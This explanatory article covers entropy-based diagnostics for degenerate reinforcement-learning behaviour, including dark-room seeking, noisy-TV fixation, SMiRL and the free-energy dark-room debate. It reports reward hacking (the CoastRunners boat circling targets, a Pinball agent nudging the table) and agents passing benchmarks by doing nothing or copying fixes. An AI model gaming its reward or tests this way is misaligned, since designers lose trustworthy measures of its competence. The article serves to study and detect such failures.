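# Diagnostic metrics for degenerate behaviour in learning agents

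## What is degenerate behaviour, and why does the score not reveal it?

A learning agent's behaviour is degenerate when it scores acceptably on the agent's own objective, or merely uses up the agent's budget, without the competence its designer wanted. For example, a simulated robot might earn its reward by sitting in a corner where nothing happens, or a game-playing program might circle the same few targets for points. Because the total score can look good while the agent does nothing useful, researchers supplement it with diagnostic metrics, which they compute from a step-by-step record of what the agent did and observed. Most of these metrics come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error, and from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication.

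### Agents, rewards and logs

An agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated room or a computer with a web browser. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the key concepts chapter of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, describes their interaction as a loop. At every step the agent receives an observation and takes an action. It also receives a reward, a number that rates how good or bad the current situation is. The environment changes in response to the action and may also change on its own.

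The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. Under a deterministic policy the same observation always leads to the same action; a stochastic policy gives each possible action a probability, and the agent draws from them at random. One run from a starting point to a stopping point is an episode, and the rewards of an episode add up to the return:

R = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Training adjusts the policy to raise the agent's expected return, or total reward. Some versions of the return shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a point now counts for more than a point later. The score that researchers report is usually the return or its average over many episodes.

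A state is a complete description of the environment. An observation is what the agent's sensors deliver, and it may omit much of the state. If a robot faces a wall while the next room is on fire, the state includes the fire but the observation does not. OpenAI warns that textbook notation often blurs the two. The difference matters for diagnosis because an agent can make its observations calm without calming the environment.

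The designer usually decides what earns reward, such as points in a game or distance covered. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience, for example from how badly it predicted its latest observation. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) explain in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* that intrinsic rewards are appealing because designing a reward for every task takes a lot of work, and an agent with a general drive to explore might learn skills that are useful for many tasks. Some intrinsic rewards encourage surprise and others encourage its absence, and the two kinds tend to fail in different ways.

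The log records a run's observations, actions and rewards in order. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, advised keeping the entire raw history, arguing that it is the only basis for anything the agent can know about its world. The log is also the only basis for anyone else to learn later what the agent did.

For agents built on language models (programs that generate text), the actions are mostly calls to tools such as a web search or a file editor, and the score is often just pass or fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the log of such an agent into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the instructions and the configuration of the tools. The execution is the loop of model responses, tool calls and error messages, which may run to thousands of steps. The outputs are the final submission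 and the grader's decision.

### Entropy

Many of the diagnostic measures rest on entropy, which expresses in bits how spread out a set of outcomes is. It starts from surprise. If an observation has probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p: zero for an observation that was certain, one bit for an even chance, two bits for a chance of one in four. Entropy is the average surprise,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the different observations.

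Suppose that in eight steps a robot sees a door four times, a window twice and a lamp twice. The proportions are ½, ¼ and ¼, and the corresponding surprises are 1, 2 and 2 bits. The entropy is therefore ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the robot had seen the door all eight times, the entropy would be zero. For a given number of different observations, entropy is highest when they are equally frequent; with three, the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Researchers apply the same formula to states and to actions.

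### Dark rooms, shelters, loops and noise

Dark-room seeking means settling in a place where little happens, so that observations are easy to predict. The name comes from a puzzle that critics raised against the theory that brains work to minimise surprise. If the theory is right, why don't animals look for a dark, unchanging room and stay in it? *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle.

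The puzzle is a practical one for artificial agents, since a programmer can build the kind of agent the critics had in mind. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built one in *SMiRL*. Their agent keeps a running model of the states it has met during the episode, and its reward for reaching a state s is log p(s), the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to s beforehand. If the list of possible states is finite, this reward can never rise above zero, and it reaches zero only when the model gave the state a probability of 1. An agent that stands still in a room where nothing changes gets ever closer to that maximum without any skill. Berseth and colleagues built the method for unstable environments, where disruption arrives whether or not the agent acts, and they note that in static ones it may find low-entropy policies trivially.

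"Shelter-hiding" is a descriptive label, not an established term in the literature. Here it means retreating from a changing world into a protected spot, where the agent neither observes nor controls the changes outside. The image comes from a cartoon in *SMiRL*, in which a robot exposed to varied weather builds a shelter and finds stable conditions inside. Berseth and colleagues meant the cartoon as a success story, which is fair because building a shelter takes some competence. The concern is an agent that merely retreats into a shelter. Dark-room seeking requires only a quiet place, whereas in shelter-hiding the world outside keeps changing and the agent has cut itself off from evidence of those changes. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. Hiding is appropriate for a robot that only has to survive a storm, but not for one that has to keep the storm from wrecking a greenhouse.

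Wasteful looping is repeating actions, or cycles of states, without making progress or gaining new information. A walking robot repeats the same leg movements but gets somewhere, and a program that reads a thermometer every minute repeats the same command but learns the current temperature, so neither is looping wastefully. Software that detects loops has to distinguish such repetition from, say, a coding agent running the same failing command twenty times without changing anything in between.

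The opposite of the dark-room problem is fixation on random noise, known as the noisy-TV problem. An agent whose intrinsic reward is its own prediction error will keep receiving reward from watching random static on a television, because it can never predict the next picture. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) ran this experiment by placing a television in a maze and giving the agent an action to change the channel. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the problem to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, and more experience reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself, which no amount of data removes. A reward for prediction error does not distinguish between the two. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper about language-model agents, also warns that rewarding surprise can fix an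 agent on irreducible noise.

Schmidhuber compares an agent that always stays in the dark with one that watches white noise. The first agent's history soon becomes entirely predictable, while no method can compress the second's. By the usual measure of information, the first agent receives almost none and the second receives a large amount, yet he calls both histories boring because neither agent has anything left to learn. This is a problem for any diagnosis that relies on a single measure. For example, a test that flags only low entropy misses the agent watching noise, and one that flags only high entropy misses the agent in the dark.

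### How a good total hides a bad policy

A return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so very different episodes can have the same return. The return does not show which events produced the rewards, in what order, or whether the agent did the task the rewards were meant to measure.

The standard example is an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people would take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to catch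 them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The learning itself had worked. Circling earned more than completing the course normally could have, so a better learning algorithm would presumably have found the lagoon sooner. OpenAI had included the game in an internal racing benchmark, where anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people do. Checking the log for the number of races finished would have corrected that impression.

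Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar case in Atari Pinball. They studied a neural network that played far better than humans, using heatmaps to mark which parts of the screen influenced its decisions. After long training, the flippers no longer appeared in the heatmaps. The agent was moving the ball close to a high-scoring switch, then nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would tilt after a few such nudges. The same study looked at a network playing Breakout, which had learned to dig tunnels at the corners of the wall, a strategy that good human players also use. Both networks had found unexpected strategies that scored highly, so a high score could not show that only the Breakout network had become good at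 its game in the sense a designer would care about.

When the reward is intrinsic, the score can hide degenerate behaviour completely, because that behaviour may earn the most reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the noisy television as a reward-hacking policy, meaning one that collects reward in a way the designer did not intend. It points out that this policy maximises the total return on which the agent trains, so the training curve would look excellent.

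Pass-or-fail grading of language-model agents has the same weakness in a cruder form. τ-bench tests whether an agent can deal with customers while following a company's rules, and its grader mainly checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. In one task, a customer wants a refund, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can also pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks.

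A better test or reward can fix a known exploit. *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents that use tools, ran a do-nothing agent on its own tasks, and it succeeded on 0 of 397. This rules out passing by doing nothing, but it doesn't show how well an agent would score if it made thirty pointless tool calls and then guessed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers cannot foresee every exploit, and that more capable agents will probably find more inventive ones. They also give examples of what a pass-or-fail score leaves out. A coding agent that passes may have understood the bug or copied the fix from the project's version history, and one that fails may have made a small syntax error or deleted an entire branch of the code. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which examined agent logs from several benchmarks, also found that agents with identical accuracy could behave very differently.

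The score can also be too low, even on τ-bench, where an idle agent scored 38 percent. Kirgis and colleagues read logs from the airline part of the benchmark and concluded that faulty and ambiguous tasks had led it to understate the reliability of the best agents by nearly 50 percent.

### Four example logs

The four logs below are for comparing the diagnostic measures and are small enough to check by hand. They are constructed, not taken from any experiment. Each contains 16 observations and the 15 actions taken between them. A move uses 1 unit of energy, and staying in place uses 0.1.

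| Agent | Observations | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | D D D D D D D D D D D D D D D D | stay, 15 times |
| Looping | A B C D A B C D A B C D A B C D | forward, 15 times |
| Noise-watching | n₁ n₂ n₃ n₄ … n₁₆, all different | stay, 15 times |
| Exploring | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 | right 7 times, stay once, left 7 times |

The looping agent moves around a ring of four places, so a step forward from D leads back to A. The noise-watching agent stays in front of a screen that shows a random image from a set of a million at each step. The chance that any image appears twice in 16 draws is only about one in 8,300, so all the images count as different in the log. The exploring agent walks along a corridor of eight cells, pauses at the far end and comes back.

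Shelter-hiding has no row of its own because its log would contain the same sixteen observations as the idle agent's. The agent has found a dark room if D is a corner of an empty house, and is hiding if D is the inside of a hut in a storm.

Now suppose the designer gives one point for every action that does not end in a crash, a fairly common way to reward survival. None of the four agents crashes, so each scores 15 points. To discourage waste, the designer then subtracts the energy each agent used. The looping agent drops to 0, which seems right, but the exploring agent, which used 14.1 units, drops to 0.9. The idle agent and the noise-watching agent used 1.5 units each and tie for the highest score, 13.5.

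## What does the entropy of observations show?

Observation entropy, written H(X), measures how varied an agent's observations are. It is calculated by applying the entropy formula to each distinct observation's share of the log. In the four example logs, the idle agent sees D sixteen times, so its entropy is 0 bits. The looping agent sees four places four times each, so each place has a share of ¼ and the entropy is 2 bits. The exploring agent sees eight cells twice each, which gives 3 bits, and the noise-watching agent sees sixteen images once each, which gives 4 bits. A low value is a reasonable warning of dark-room seeking. A high value is harder to interpret, because the noise-watching agent has the highest entropy even though it watched static for the whole run.

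The formula also doesn't account for the order of observations. An agent that moved unpredictably among the looping agent's four places, seeing each equally often, would score the same 2 bits.

### Counting, and why it comes out low

Statisticians call this method the plug-in estimator, because it plugs the observed shares into the formula in place of the true probabilities. It works well when there are few possible observations and many samples. The noise-watching agent's screen shows one of a million equally likely images each time, so the true entropy is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. The estimate is 4 bits, the maximum for sixteen samples, since they contain at most sixteen different values. An estimate from N observations cannot exceed log₂ N bits.

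The error runs in a predictable direction. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives a short proof that counting underestimates entropy on average. The curve −p log p bends downwards, so random errors in the shares lower the result more than they raise it. With K possible observations and N samples, the average shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/2N nats. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits.)

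The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) explains that when K is unknown, the usual substitute is the number of different values in the sample. For the noise log, this adds 15/32 of a nat, or 0.68 bits, and the corrected estimate of 4.68 bits is still about 15 bits too low. Using the true K of a million would be worse, because the correction would be over 31,000 nats. The formula holds only when samples are plentiful, and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) proves that even estimating entropy directly from counts is reliable in the worst case only when samples far outnumber possible observations.

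McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method, however sophisticated, can use N observations to guarantee, with high confidence and for every possible distribution, that the entropy is greater than about 2 log₂ N bits plus a constant. A sample looks much the same whether the number of rare outcomes is a large multiple of N² or vastly more, because none of them is likely to appear twice in either case. Doubling the number of observations therefore raises the best possible guarantee by only 2 bits.

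### Density models and nearest neighbours

Another approach is to fit a density model q, which assigns a probability to every possible observation, and then average −log₂ q(x) over observations not used to fit it. McAllester and Stratos recommend this for estimating large entropies. The expected result is never below the true entropy, and equals it only if q matches the true distribution exactly.

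The overestimate can be large. One simple model starts by treating a million images as equally likely and adds one to an image's count each time it appears. Its average surprise on the noise log is 19.9 bits, which is correct. On the idle agent's log, assuming that D is one of the million images, its average surprise is 17.2 bits, although the true entropy is zero. Sixteen identical observations are far too few to shift most of the model's probability to D from the images the agent never saw.

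Exact repeats are rare in continuous observations such as joint angles or camera images, so a count would treat nearly every reading as new. The Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator measures crowding instead. For each observation i, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other observation and the volume Vᵢ of a ball with that radius. About k of the N observations lie in the ball, so the density there is roughly k/(N·Vᵢ) and the surprise is the logarithm of the inverse. Averaging over the log and adding a small correction gives

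H ≈ (1/N) Σ ln(N·Vᵢ / k) + ln k − ψ(k),

where ψ is a standard function called the digamma. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) applied this estimator to images by measuring distances between the outputs of a randomly initialised neural network. It remains in use, for instance in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

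The result depends on the units. Measuring a robot's position in centimetres instead of metres adds 6.6 bits per dimension without any change in behaviour. The estimator also fails when observations repeat exactly, which is the kind of behaviour a diagnosis is meant to detect, because the distances are then zero and their logarithms are minus infinity. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration* (2023) avoids this by dropping the constants and adding 1 inside the logarithm. The resulting value works as a training reward but is no longer an entropy in bits.

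### One episode or a whole lifetime

Suppose an agent plays eight episodes of equal length, and in each one it goes to a different dark corner and stays there. The entropy of its observations is zero within each episode, but if a researcher pools all eight episodes, it is 3 bits, the same as the exploring agent's.

Episode entropy is the average entropy of the observations within single episodes, and lifetime entropy is the entropy of the observations pooled across episodes. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024) note in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* that episode entropy can never exceed lifetime entropy. For episodes of equal length, the difference is the information that an observation gives about which episode it came from. In the example, the difference is the full 3 bits because seeing a corner identifies the episode. A large difference can mean that the agent sits still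 in changing surroundings or that it explores somewhere new in each episode. The entropies of the single episodes distinguish the two cases.

The distinction also matters for agents trained to maximise entropy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a three-state environment in which every policy that maximises state-visitation entropy moves to a random, uninformative state and stays there. This entropy is calculated from the probability of being in each state, so a random choice at the start counts as variety even if the agent never moves again.

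Novelty rewards can likewise be measured over all of training or within each episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) shows that a bonus for novelty over all of training runs out in places the agent has already visited, and the agent may then abandon a valuable area. A bonus that resets each episode favours covering everything again in every episode. *ELEMENT* (2024) combines the two and notes that episodic entropy is difficult to use in practice because it is a single number, available only at the end of the episode, that doesn't show which steps contributed to it.

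### A test on two billion steps

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) tested whether observation entropy, which they call input entropy, could help judge agents after the fact. They recorded seven agents in the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, and five of the seven in Minecraft, where the task was to collect wood. One agent did nothing and one chose actions at random. Of the five learning agents, one trained only on the task reward. The other four used two curiosity methods, each with and without the task reward. One of these methods, random network distillation (RND), rewards an agent for images on which one network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network.

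Each agent ran for 100 million frames per Atari game or 12 million in Minecraft, about 2.1 billion steps in all. To make counting possible, the researchers shrank every frame to an 8 × 8 greyscale image with four brightness levels. They counted identical images over each agent's lifetime, computed the entropy, and estimated information gain and empowerment.

They then compared the results with the task reward and with "human similarity", the number of different images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. Over the 26 pairings of agent and game, input entropy had a correlation of 0.54 with task reward. Its correlation with human similarity was 0.89, higher than task reward's 0.67. Some of the 0.89 correlation may be due to the choice of similarity measure, since it fell to 0.77 with an alternative that compares how often images occurred.

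The results differ greatly between games. The entropies below are in nats.

| Game | Idle agent | Random agent | Agent with the highest task reward | Correlation of entropy with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0 | 7.93 | 16.64 | 0.85 |
| Seaquest | 6.70 | 12.42 | 14.62 | 0.28 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1.90 | 7.18 | 7.49 | 0.19 |
| Minecraft | 9.41 | 16.23 | 14.80 | 0.98 |

Matusch and colleagues treat the single-game correlations as exploratory because each is based on only five or seven agents. The 0.98 correlation for Minecraft is especially weak evidence because it comes almost entirely from the gap between the idle agent and the other four. Those four earned nearly identical rewards, and the one with the highest reward had the lowest entropy of the four. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best player earned thousands of times more reward than an agent pressing random buttons, but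 their entropies were nearly the same.

In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest entropy of any agent. Matusch and colleagues suggest that moving the camera at random produces many images that look different. The agent's entropy of 16.23 nats is also very close to the maximum for 12 million samples, ln 12,000,000 ≈ 16.30, so nearly every frame was new and more variety could barely have raised the entropy. The idle agent's entropy is zero in Breakout but not in Seaquest, where enemies appear whether or not the player moves.

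The obvious remedy is to count only differences that matter. Lidayan, Du and colleagues did this for the game Crafter, which is similar to Minecraft, in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025). They described each state by the object the player was facing, the contents of the inventory and any improvement in the player's condition, so that slightly different arrangements of trees would not count as new. In both adults and children, higher lifetime entropy correlated with more achievements in the game. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Surprisingly, the agent trained on an entropy-based reward ended with lower entropy than the other artificial agents, possibly because its reward used a different description of the state from the researchers' own.

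### The noisy television

The noisy-TV problem is the same weakness in an agent that is rewarded for surprise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* states that once the agent's model is perfect, its average reward equals the entropy of the next image. This is zero in a predictable corridor but stays above zero in front of a random screen. A predictable source can also keep the reward above zero if the model is too weak to learn it.

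The study's maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. Adding the television slowed the curious agents drastically, though in long enough runs they sometimes reached the goal consistently. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) found a similar effect in a grid world where one action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. An agent with a prediction-error reward visited far fewer states, whereas one that discounted its estimate of the noise was almost unaffected.

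A newer experiment shows that the problem can corrupt a diagnostic metric as well as a reward. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an RND agent with a goal-seeking agent in a grid with a noisy television, whose images counted as extra states. The RND agent covered 91 percent of the states and the goal-seeking agent 36 percent, so the RND agent would have looked like a much better explorer by coverage alone. But it also spent two to four times as long in the television room, and the television reduced its success rate slightly more, by about 11 percent against 8.

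*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits observation entropy into the parts that such a metric mixes together. If h is the agent's history and Z the hidden state of the world, then

H(O | h) = E[H(O | Z, h)] + I(O; Z | h).

The first term on the right is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the state. The second is the information the observation gives about the state. A television showing pure static contributes only to the first term, while an unmapped room also contributes to the second. Observation entropy is the sum of the two terms, so it cannot be used to distinguish the static from the room.

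Recent training methods try to remove the noise term. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a second network to estimate how much prediction error will remain after learning, and rewards the agent only for error above that estimate. In a grid world with both learnable and random transitions, this agent learned a more accurate model, and learned it faster, than agents rewarded for prediction error, for reaching rarely visited states, or by RND. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* instead rewards improvement in the model's predictions. In one test, a simulated car had an extra control that could freeze it and return random readings. This noise reduced the method's coverage of the possible positions and speeds by 12 percent, compared with 33 to 86 percent for six other methods. Without the noise, however, four of those six covered more than it did.

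Progress in particular environments has not solved the general problem of noise. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent covered every cell of a large grid despite a noisy television. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) says that learning a representation in which surprise is robust to noise is still an open problem.

Viteri and colleagues show that better optimisation would not help if the reward is flawed. Their example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off. It can instead play with the display, which shows partly random digits and colours according to known rules. They prove that every policy that maximises the discounted surprise reward skips the inspection, because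 the display stays unpredictable even though the agent learns nothing about the machine from it.

### When observation entropy approximates state entropy

The designer usually cares about the states of the environment, while the log may contain only observations. Zamboni and colleagues ask how far apart the two entropies can be. In the worst case, where every state produces the same observation, the observation entropy is zero whatever the agent does. Their most useful result is a lower bound on the state entropy H(S):

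H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X | S)

The sensor noise, H(X | S), is the entropy of the observations when the state is known, averaged over the states the agent visits. The joint entropy of the state and observation is H(S) + H(X | S), and it is at least as high as the entropy of the observation alone, so H(X) ≤ H(S) + H(X | S). If the sensor is noiseless, H(X | S) is zero, and the state entropy is at least as high as the observation entropy.

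For the noise-watching agent, if the image on the screen is not part of the state, H(X) and H(X | S) are both 19.9 bits and the guarantee is zero, which is correct for an agent that never moves. But if the environment's programmer stores the image as part of the state, the state entropy is 19.9 bits, and the bound does not reveal the problem.

Low observation entropy guarantees much less. The exact relation, a standard identity, is

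H(S) − H(X) = H(S | X) − H(X | S),

so the state entropy can exceed the observation entropy by as much as H(S | X), the uncertainty about the state that remains after seeing the observation. Suppose an agent sits in a windowless hut while the weather outside takes eight forms equally often. Its observation entropy is zero and the state entropy is 3 bits.

Zamboni and colleagues also give bounds that depend only on the observation matrix O, whose entries are the probabilities of each observation in each state:

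log(1/σ_max(O°⁻¹)) ≤ H(S) − H(X) ≤ log σ_max(O)

Here σ_max is the largest singular value, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and O°⁻¹ replaces each entry of O with its reciprocal. The upper bound is wrong as printed. If two equally common states produce the same observation, the entropies differ by 1 bit, but σ_max(O) is √2, so the bound is only half a bit. The lower bound on H(S) above has a separate proof and is unaffected.

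Their experiments in small grid worlds agree with the sound result. When the sensors were fairly reliable, agents that maximised observation entropy achieved nearly as much state entropy as agents with access to the true states. With noisier sensors, they still raised their observation entropy, but their state entropy fell well short. In a third grid, where some observations were almost random and others nearly exact, penalising the unreliable observations led the agent to seek out the reliable ones and narrowed the gap. This method requires knowing in advance how noisy each observation is.

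## When is low entropy a fault, and when is it a skill?

Low entropy is a fault when the agent achieves it without effort by settling where little disturbs it, and a skill when the agent has to keep working against disturbances to maintain it. The log may look much the same in both cases. A robot parked in an empty cupboard and a robot keeping its balance while boxes hit it can both record nearly constant joint angles. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued about the first case for years, and machine-learning researchers have since trained agents that show both.

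### The dark-room debate

A 2012 dialogue between Friston, Thornton and Clark discusses Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things survive by avoiding surprise. Thornton, who speaks for information theory, raises a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often each raw sensation occurs, the principle implies that every animal should find the dullest place it can and stay there. If the animal may interpret its sensations however it likes, this problem disappears, but the principle then seems true by definition.

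Friston answers that surprise exists only relative to a model. A dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of the sensations. Organisms minimise H(s | m), the average surprise of those sensations under a model m, which includes everything that evolution and experience have led the animal to expect. If p(s) is the frequency of a sensation and m(s) the probability the model gives it, then

average surprise = −Σ p(s) log₂ m(s) = H(s) + D(p‖m),

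where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise due to the model's mismatch with the frequencies. The dark room removes only the first term.

An example shows that the reply can work. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1/16 and divides the rest equally among eight daylight scenes. Each moment in the dark then has a surprise of 4 bits. Outside, where the eight scenes are equally common, the average is 3.1 bits. Leaving the dark lowers the animal's surprise even though it raises the entropy of its sensations from 0 to 3 bits.

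But this requires the model to stay fixed. Suppose the animal learns by counting observations, and its initial model counts as sixteen of them. After sixteen moments in the dark, its probability of darkness has risen to 17/32. Another dark moment now gives 0.9 bits of surprise and a daylight scene gives 4.1, so the animal should stay in the dark.

Sun and Firestone develop this weakness in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), drawing on the philosopher Colin Klein. An agent can remove a mismatch between its prediction and the world by changing either one, and changing the prediction is often easier. Hunger does not give the agent a reason to leave a dark room, because hunger there is highly predictable. A prediction that no evidence could revise would get the agent out, but people seem to revise predictions such as "I drink when I'm thirsty", for instance when they fast.

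More broadly, they object that the reply redefines surprise. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they don't stay in them, a suitable self-prediction could explain any behaviour. They compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as either false or empty. Thornton had made a related point in 2012 with imaginary robot cameras at a football match. All of them minimise surprise, but because they assign probabilities differently, one never moves, while another wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.

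Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that brains hold "optimistic predictions", such as adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and act to make them come true. They say the theory becomes testable once someone specifies an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations. That is a fair answer for an artificial agent, because its programmer can write down the expectations before the test. But the expectations then function as a goal. Berseth and colleagues showed this in Tetris. When they started their agent's density model with pictures of a checkerboard, the agent tried to build a checkerboard. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, similarly object that whether a prediction is optimistic depends on what the agent wants. They add that pessimistic predictions should also be self-fulfilling, yet someone who expects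 to drink too much at a party may ask friends to prevent it.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), take a different route. An agent that minimises surprise over a long period, they argue, must reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will accept some surprise now and explore. In their formalism the agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. Leaving out some technical terms, this is

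G = −E[log p(o | C)] − expected information gain,

where p(o | C) is the probability of an observation o under the agent's preferences C, and information gain is the reduction in its uncertainty. The second term favours leaving a room if there is something to learn outside.

Reducing long-run surprise does not justify an exploration term in every world. If an agent knows that its room will stay dark for ever, its future surprise is already zero, and exploring cannot reduce it. Exploring helps if the agent will eventually have to leave, or if trouble will reach it inside. Sun and Firestone complain that Seth and colleagues never specify how long the long run is, but the designer of an artificial agent can set its length.

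Even when an environment offers something to learn, an agent can eventually learn all of it. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, trained an agent without preferences on a reward for information gain, approximated by visit counts, minus a penalty for randomness. In a 10 × 10 maze, its best 20-episode average for reaching the exit was 79 percent, but the rate had fallen to 4 percent by the end of training. They had predicted a decline, since a fully learned maze offers no more information. An agent rewarded for reaching the exit still reached it every time at the end of 14 of its 15 runs. Curiosity therefore gets an agent out of a dark room it doesn't yet understand, but the agent needs another reason to stay out.

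### Why SMiRL learns Tetris

SMiRL has no built-in preferences either, unless a researcher supplies them, as in the checkerboard experiment. Its reward is log p(s) under a density model. In the standard version, Berseth and colleagues reset this model at the start of each episode and refit it after every step. The policy also takes the model's parameters and the time as inputs, because the same state can earn a different reward later in the episode.

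In SMiRL's Tetris experiment, the board has 4 × 10 cells, and the density model treats each cell separately, recording the fraction of the episode for which it has held a block. If a cell has been empty in nine frames out of ten, finding it empty again gives 0.15 bits of surprise, and finding it full gives 3.3 bits. A growing pile is surprising because it keeps filling cells that used to be empty. New pieces arrive whatever the agent does, so it can only keep the board familiar by clearing rows. After training, SMiRL played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained directly on a penalty for losing.

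An agent learns skill from an unstable environment only if it cannot escape by ending the episode. In Tetris, Berseth and colleagues' agent at first learned to stack pieces quickly in a single tower, which ended the game before much variety could build up. It had another reason to end early, since the log-probability of a board is never above zero and extra steps can therefore never raise the total. The researchers changed the game so that the board was cleared after a loss and the episode continued. In the shooting game Doom, the agent tended to get itself killed as soon as possible and return to a familiar starting position, so they made it invulnerable during training.

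In a static world there are no disturbances to work against, and standing still is enough.

### The relative entropy gap

To measure how unstable an environment is, Berseth and colleagues compare the entropies reached by three agents: SMiRL, the novelty-seeking method RND, and a random agent. The relative entropy gap is

(H_RND − H_random) + (H_SMiRL − H_random).

In an unstable world, random behaviour already produces about as much entropy as novelty-seeking does, but SMiRL can greatly reduce it, so the gap is negative. The gap is positive in a stable world, where RND can raise entropy well above a random agent's but SMiRL can lower it only slightly.

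| Game | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Relative entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

Tetris and Berzerk fit the description well. The middle of the table is harder to read because the two differences can cancel, so they are more informative than their sum. In Gravitar both agents moved the entropy a long way in their intended directions, but the sum is only 4.3. In River Raid both moved it the wrong way, with SMiRL ending with more entropy than the random agent and RND with less. That is a failure of training or estimation, but the gap of 0.3 makes the game look neutral.

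The gap also describes an environment, and says little about whether an agent behaves well in it. Assault has the most negative gap in the table, and there SMiRL hid on the left of the screen while also shooting enemy ships accurately. (Anyone checking these figures should know that an appendix to the SMiRL paper swaps the gaps for Tetris and two Doom games.)

### Letting the agent choose a direction

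Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that chooses between seeking surprise and avoiding it. Before each episode it picks one of two rewards, log p(s) or −log p(s). The choice is a two-armed bandit problem, meaning that the agent must find the better of two options by trying both. It prefers the option with the higher average signal so far, plus a bonus for one it has seldom tried. The signal for an episode is

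f = |H_agent − H_random| / H_random,

where both entropies come from the density model at the end of the episode. If a random agent ends with 10 bits, an agent that ends with 4 scores 60 percent and one that ends with 13 scores 30 percent. Hugessen and colleagues reason that a random agent cannot respond to what it sees, so an agent whose entropy is very different must be exerting control.

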